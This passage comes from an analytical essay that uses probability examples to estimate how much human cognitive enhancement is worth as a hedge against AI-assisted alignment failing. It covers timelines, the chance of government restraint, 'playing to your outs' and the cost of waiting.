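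The 44% is easy to overinterpret. Almost every future with 30 years left is a slow one, so the multiplier is very nearly the failure rate in slow worlds divided by the overall failure rate, 30/54. If AI assistance always failed in fast worlds, the multiplier would drop to 0.42, but the chance that the hedge is needed and has time would stay at 4.9%, because the added failures would be in worlds where the hedge could not have helped anyway.

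Lowering the failure rate in slow worlds reduces the hedge's value most. If AI assistance failed in only 10% of them, the 4.9% would fall to 1.7%. A funder therefore learns more by asking how often AI assistance would fail given decades than how badly it would do in a rush.

The same example shows how Benson-Tilsen's figure for finishing in 40 years instead of 50 shrinks as his assumptions go.

| Assumptions | Reduction in risk |
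|---|---|
| Constant 5% hazard, ruin otherwise certain | 5.2 points |
| Mixture of fast and slow worlds, ruin otherwise certain | 3.1 |
| AI assistance fails in 54% of futures, whatever the timing | 1.7 |
| AI assistance fails mostly in fast worlds | 0.9 |
| Enhanced people also succeed only half the time | 0.5 |

The correlation roughly halves the hedge's value. Correcting for the chance that nobody needs the hedge roughly halves it again, and so does correcting for the chance that it doesn't work. That leaves about half a point, a tenth of the original figure, which might still be worth a good deal of money by Benson-Tilsen's standards.

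### How much of the value depends on restraint

So far the example has no restraint in it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that governments hold back superintelligence for 30 years, whichever kind of world this is. Enhanced people then have enough time in all of those futures, and AI assistance still fails in 54% of them. The chance that the hedge is needed and has time becomes

0.95 × 4.9% + 0.05 × 54% ≈ 7.3%.

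Restraint is fairly unlikely, but allowing for it raises the value of the hedge by half. The effect is this large because restraint adds time in the fast worlds, where AI assistance usually fails. It also weakens the correlation, which raises the multiplier from 0.56 to 0.67.

Restraint matters even more to someone with shorter timelines. If slow worlds have a probability of only 10%, AI assistance fails in 66% of futures, but the chance that it fails and there is still enough time is 1.3%. The same 5% chance of restraint raises that to 4.5%, with nearly three-quarters of the total coming from the restrained futures. A reader of the *FAQ* objected that enhancement needs the world to choose a shutdown like Plan S. Benson-Tilsen replied that he doesn't expect AGI very soon, and that enhancement has substantial value even for people who do. On these numbers, the objection is mostly right for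 people with very short timelines, but mostly wrong for those who give slow progress a 40% chance.

| | No restraint | 1% chance of 30 years' restraint | 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow worlds 40% likely | 4.9% | 5.4% | 7.3% |
| Slow worlds 10% likely | 1.3% | 1.9% | 4.5% |

The 1% column matters because 5% is at the top of the range for the chance that a deal like Plan A lasts until 2058. At 1%, someone who thinks slow worlds are unlikely gets less than half as much value from the hedge as at 5%.

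These figures are also somewhat too high, because they assume that 30 extra years would not improve AI assistance. If the delay cut the failure rate of AI assistance to 30%, the 7.3% would become 6.1% and the 4.5% would become 2.7%.

### If the correlation runs the other way

AI assistance might fail more often in slow worlds, for instance because AI lacks some ability that both alignment and superintelligence require. Swap the two failure rates, so that AI assistance fails in 30% of fast worlds and 70% of slow ones. It then fails in 46% of futures, a little less often than before. But the chance of failure with enough time is

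0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 0.7 × 40% ≈ 11.3%.

Without a correlation, the figure would be 7.4%, so the correlation raises the hedge's value by 52%. The hedge is also worth more than twice as much as it was when failures were concentrated in fast worlds.

The hedge can gain only a limited amount in this way. The probability that AI assistance fails if there is enough time cannot be more than 100%, so the multiplier cannot be more than 1/P(failure). That limit is about 1.05 for somebody who expects AI assistance to fail in 95% of futures, and 5 for somebody who expects it to fail in 20%.

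### Planning for the worlds where one can still win

Supporters of enhancement can answer these small numbers with Benson-Tilsen's argument in the *FAQ* that people in a dire situation should "play to our outs". He means that they should aim at whatever could still bring overall success, however unlikely, and resist small gains that don't change the outcome. He sees few outs if AGI is coming in five years and alignment is hard, so he would give more weight to the futures that leave time for something to work.

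Jeffrey Ladish had made the general argument in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a response to Yudkowsky's suggestion that people facing near-certain doom should try to "die with dignity". Ladish preferred an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind usually loses by trying to limit the damage, so it is better to work out which cards could still win the game and play as if one of them is coming.

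The argument is partly just arithmetic. The value of any project is

sum over all worlds of P(world) × (how much the project raises the chance of survival there).

If nothing anyone does can help in some future, that future adds zero to the value of every project, so ignoring it cannot change which project is best. Even if most futures are like this, enhancement's failure to help in them is not an objection to it. But the remaining futures keep their original probabilities, so a funder who ignores the hopeless ones would be wrong to treat the rest as if they were likely.

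The case for enhancement therefore depends heavily on how hopeless the other worlds are. In the original example, 42% of futures are fast worlds where AI assistance fails. A programme that brought enhancement forward from 50 years to 40 would reduce risk by about half a percentage point. A project with the same budget that improved how people check the work of AI helpers, for example, would do as much good if it rescued only one in 90 of those fast worlds. Benson-Tilsen's case for looking past very short timelines works only if such projects would rescue fewer than that. This may be so if he is right that today's researchers could not solve alignment even with 50 years to work on it. Somebody who thinks ordinary safety research has a decent chance of helping should probably fund that research first.

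Commenters on Ladish's post worried about this kind of judgement. One pointed out that, unlike a card player who knows what is in the deck, nobody knows all of humanity's outs, or even whether the known ones are a large share of them. A plan that looks like the only hope might harm another that nobody has noticed. Ladish agreed that finding real outs is very hard and said he did not know of any.

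Another commenter's objection applies more directly to enhancement. The commenter thought that when a player's out is just that the next few turns will be less devastating than expected, playing to that out is nearly always worse than making generally good moves. For somebody with short timelines, "AI turns out to be slow" is an out of this type. If AI is slow, ordinary alignment researchers also get several more decades, and enhancement has to compete with everything else they might do with the time.

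### Does this favour improbable worlds?

Yudkowsky worried that people slip into what Ladish calls "comfortable improbabilities". They assume something because their plan needs it, then assume something else, and end up planning for a world they have no reason to expect. One commenter recalls Yudkowsky saying that a person can do this about once before it becomes a bad idea. Ladish responds that any plan that could succeed will need several things to go right. He thinks it is legitimate to work on one of them, even if the others are unlikely to happen in time.

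Both points seem right, and multiplying the probabilities reconciles them. Enhancement needs AI assistance to fail with enough time left, which has a 4.9% chance in the example. It also needs the technique to work and the people it produces to succeed. If those have chances of 60% and 50%, the total is about 1.5%. Nothing is wrong with working on a plan that has a 1.5% chance of being what saves the world, but it would be a mistake to assume each condition in turn without multiplying their probabilities.

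Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, similarly recommends weighing each timeline scenario by its probability and its "leverage", the expected impact of a given strategy if the scenario comes true. It compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and concludes that work against AI takeover probably has the highest leverage if full automation is 2 to 10 years away. It advises people who can start useful work immediately to focus on the shorter end of that range, and funders to focus on the longer end.

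That is a problem for the hedge, because even in their latest scenario, AI research is automated 13 years before strong enhancement would arrive on the short estimate. Their reasons also support the correlation. If AI comes later, they expect takeoff to be slower and money, knowledge and government attention to have grown, so the world is more likely to deal with the danger without any particular funder's help. Against the correlation, they agree with Carlsmith that AI built in the current way may be unusually safe, and point to how much it learns about human values from human text.

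But leverage also depends on the strategy, and Forethought accepts that slow strategies are worth most when timelines are long. Bringing enhancement forward has no leverage in a 2027 scenario, however pressing it is.

Forethought also considers how good the future is likely to be if people avoid an AI takeover, which the formula for the hedge leaves out. One of its two authors roughly estimated that this future would be about 1.9 times as good if automation came in 2035 rather than 2045, and the other estimated about 1.6 times. Their main reason was that authoritarian governments would probably have more influence later. If the same held for the 2060s, preventing a takeover then would be worth only 50% to 60% as much as preventing one in the 2030s. They warn that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day, so this is a weak reason to value the hedge less.

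Enhancement also has little to offer if it is cut short. A commenter under *broad timelines* expects that work aimed at short timelines will usually still be useful if timelines turn out to be long, but that work aimed at long timelines is less likely to be useful if they turn out to be short. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* makes an exception for alignment research that needs many years, because AI systems could complete an unfinished research agenda. They could not finish raising a child early in the same way. But an unfinished agenda pays off only if the AI that inherits it does good work, so it doesn't insure against the failure of AI assistance, though it does make success more likely.

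### The cost of waiting to find out

Benson-Tilsen expects that funders who wait to see whether AI is slow before paying for enhancement will regret it. Ten years from now, he writes, they will have somewhat longer timelines and will wish they had started in 2026. He says he regrets not having started a decade ago himself.

The example partly supports him. If superintelligence has not arrived after ten years, the chance that this is a slow world rises from 40% to 82%, and the chance of having another 30 years doubles from 16% to 33%, so the hedge would look twice as attractive as it does now. But enhanced people would then be ready 40 years from today instead of 30. Judged from today, the chance that they are needed and in time would be 3.6% instead of 4.9%, so waiting loses about a quarter of the hedge's value.

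Waiting would also save money, because in 64% of futures superintelligence arrives during those ten years and the funder never has to pay for enhancement. Waiting could be the better choice if the funder spends that money on work that rescues even a small share of those futures, but the saving is worth nothing if the money is still unspent when a misaligned superintelligence arrives.
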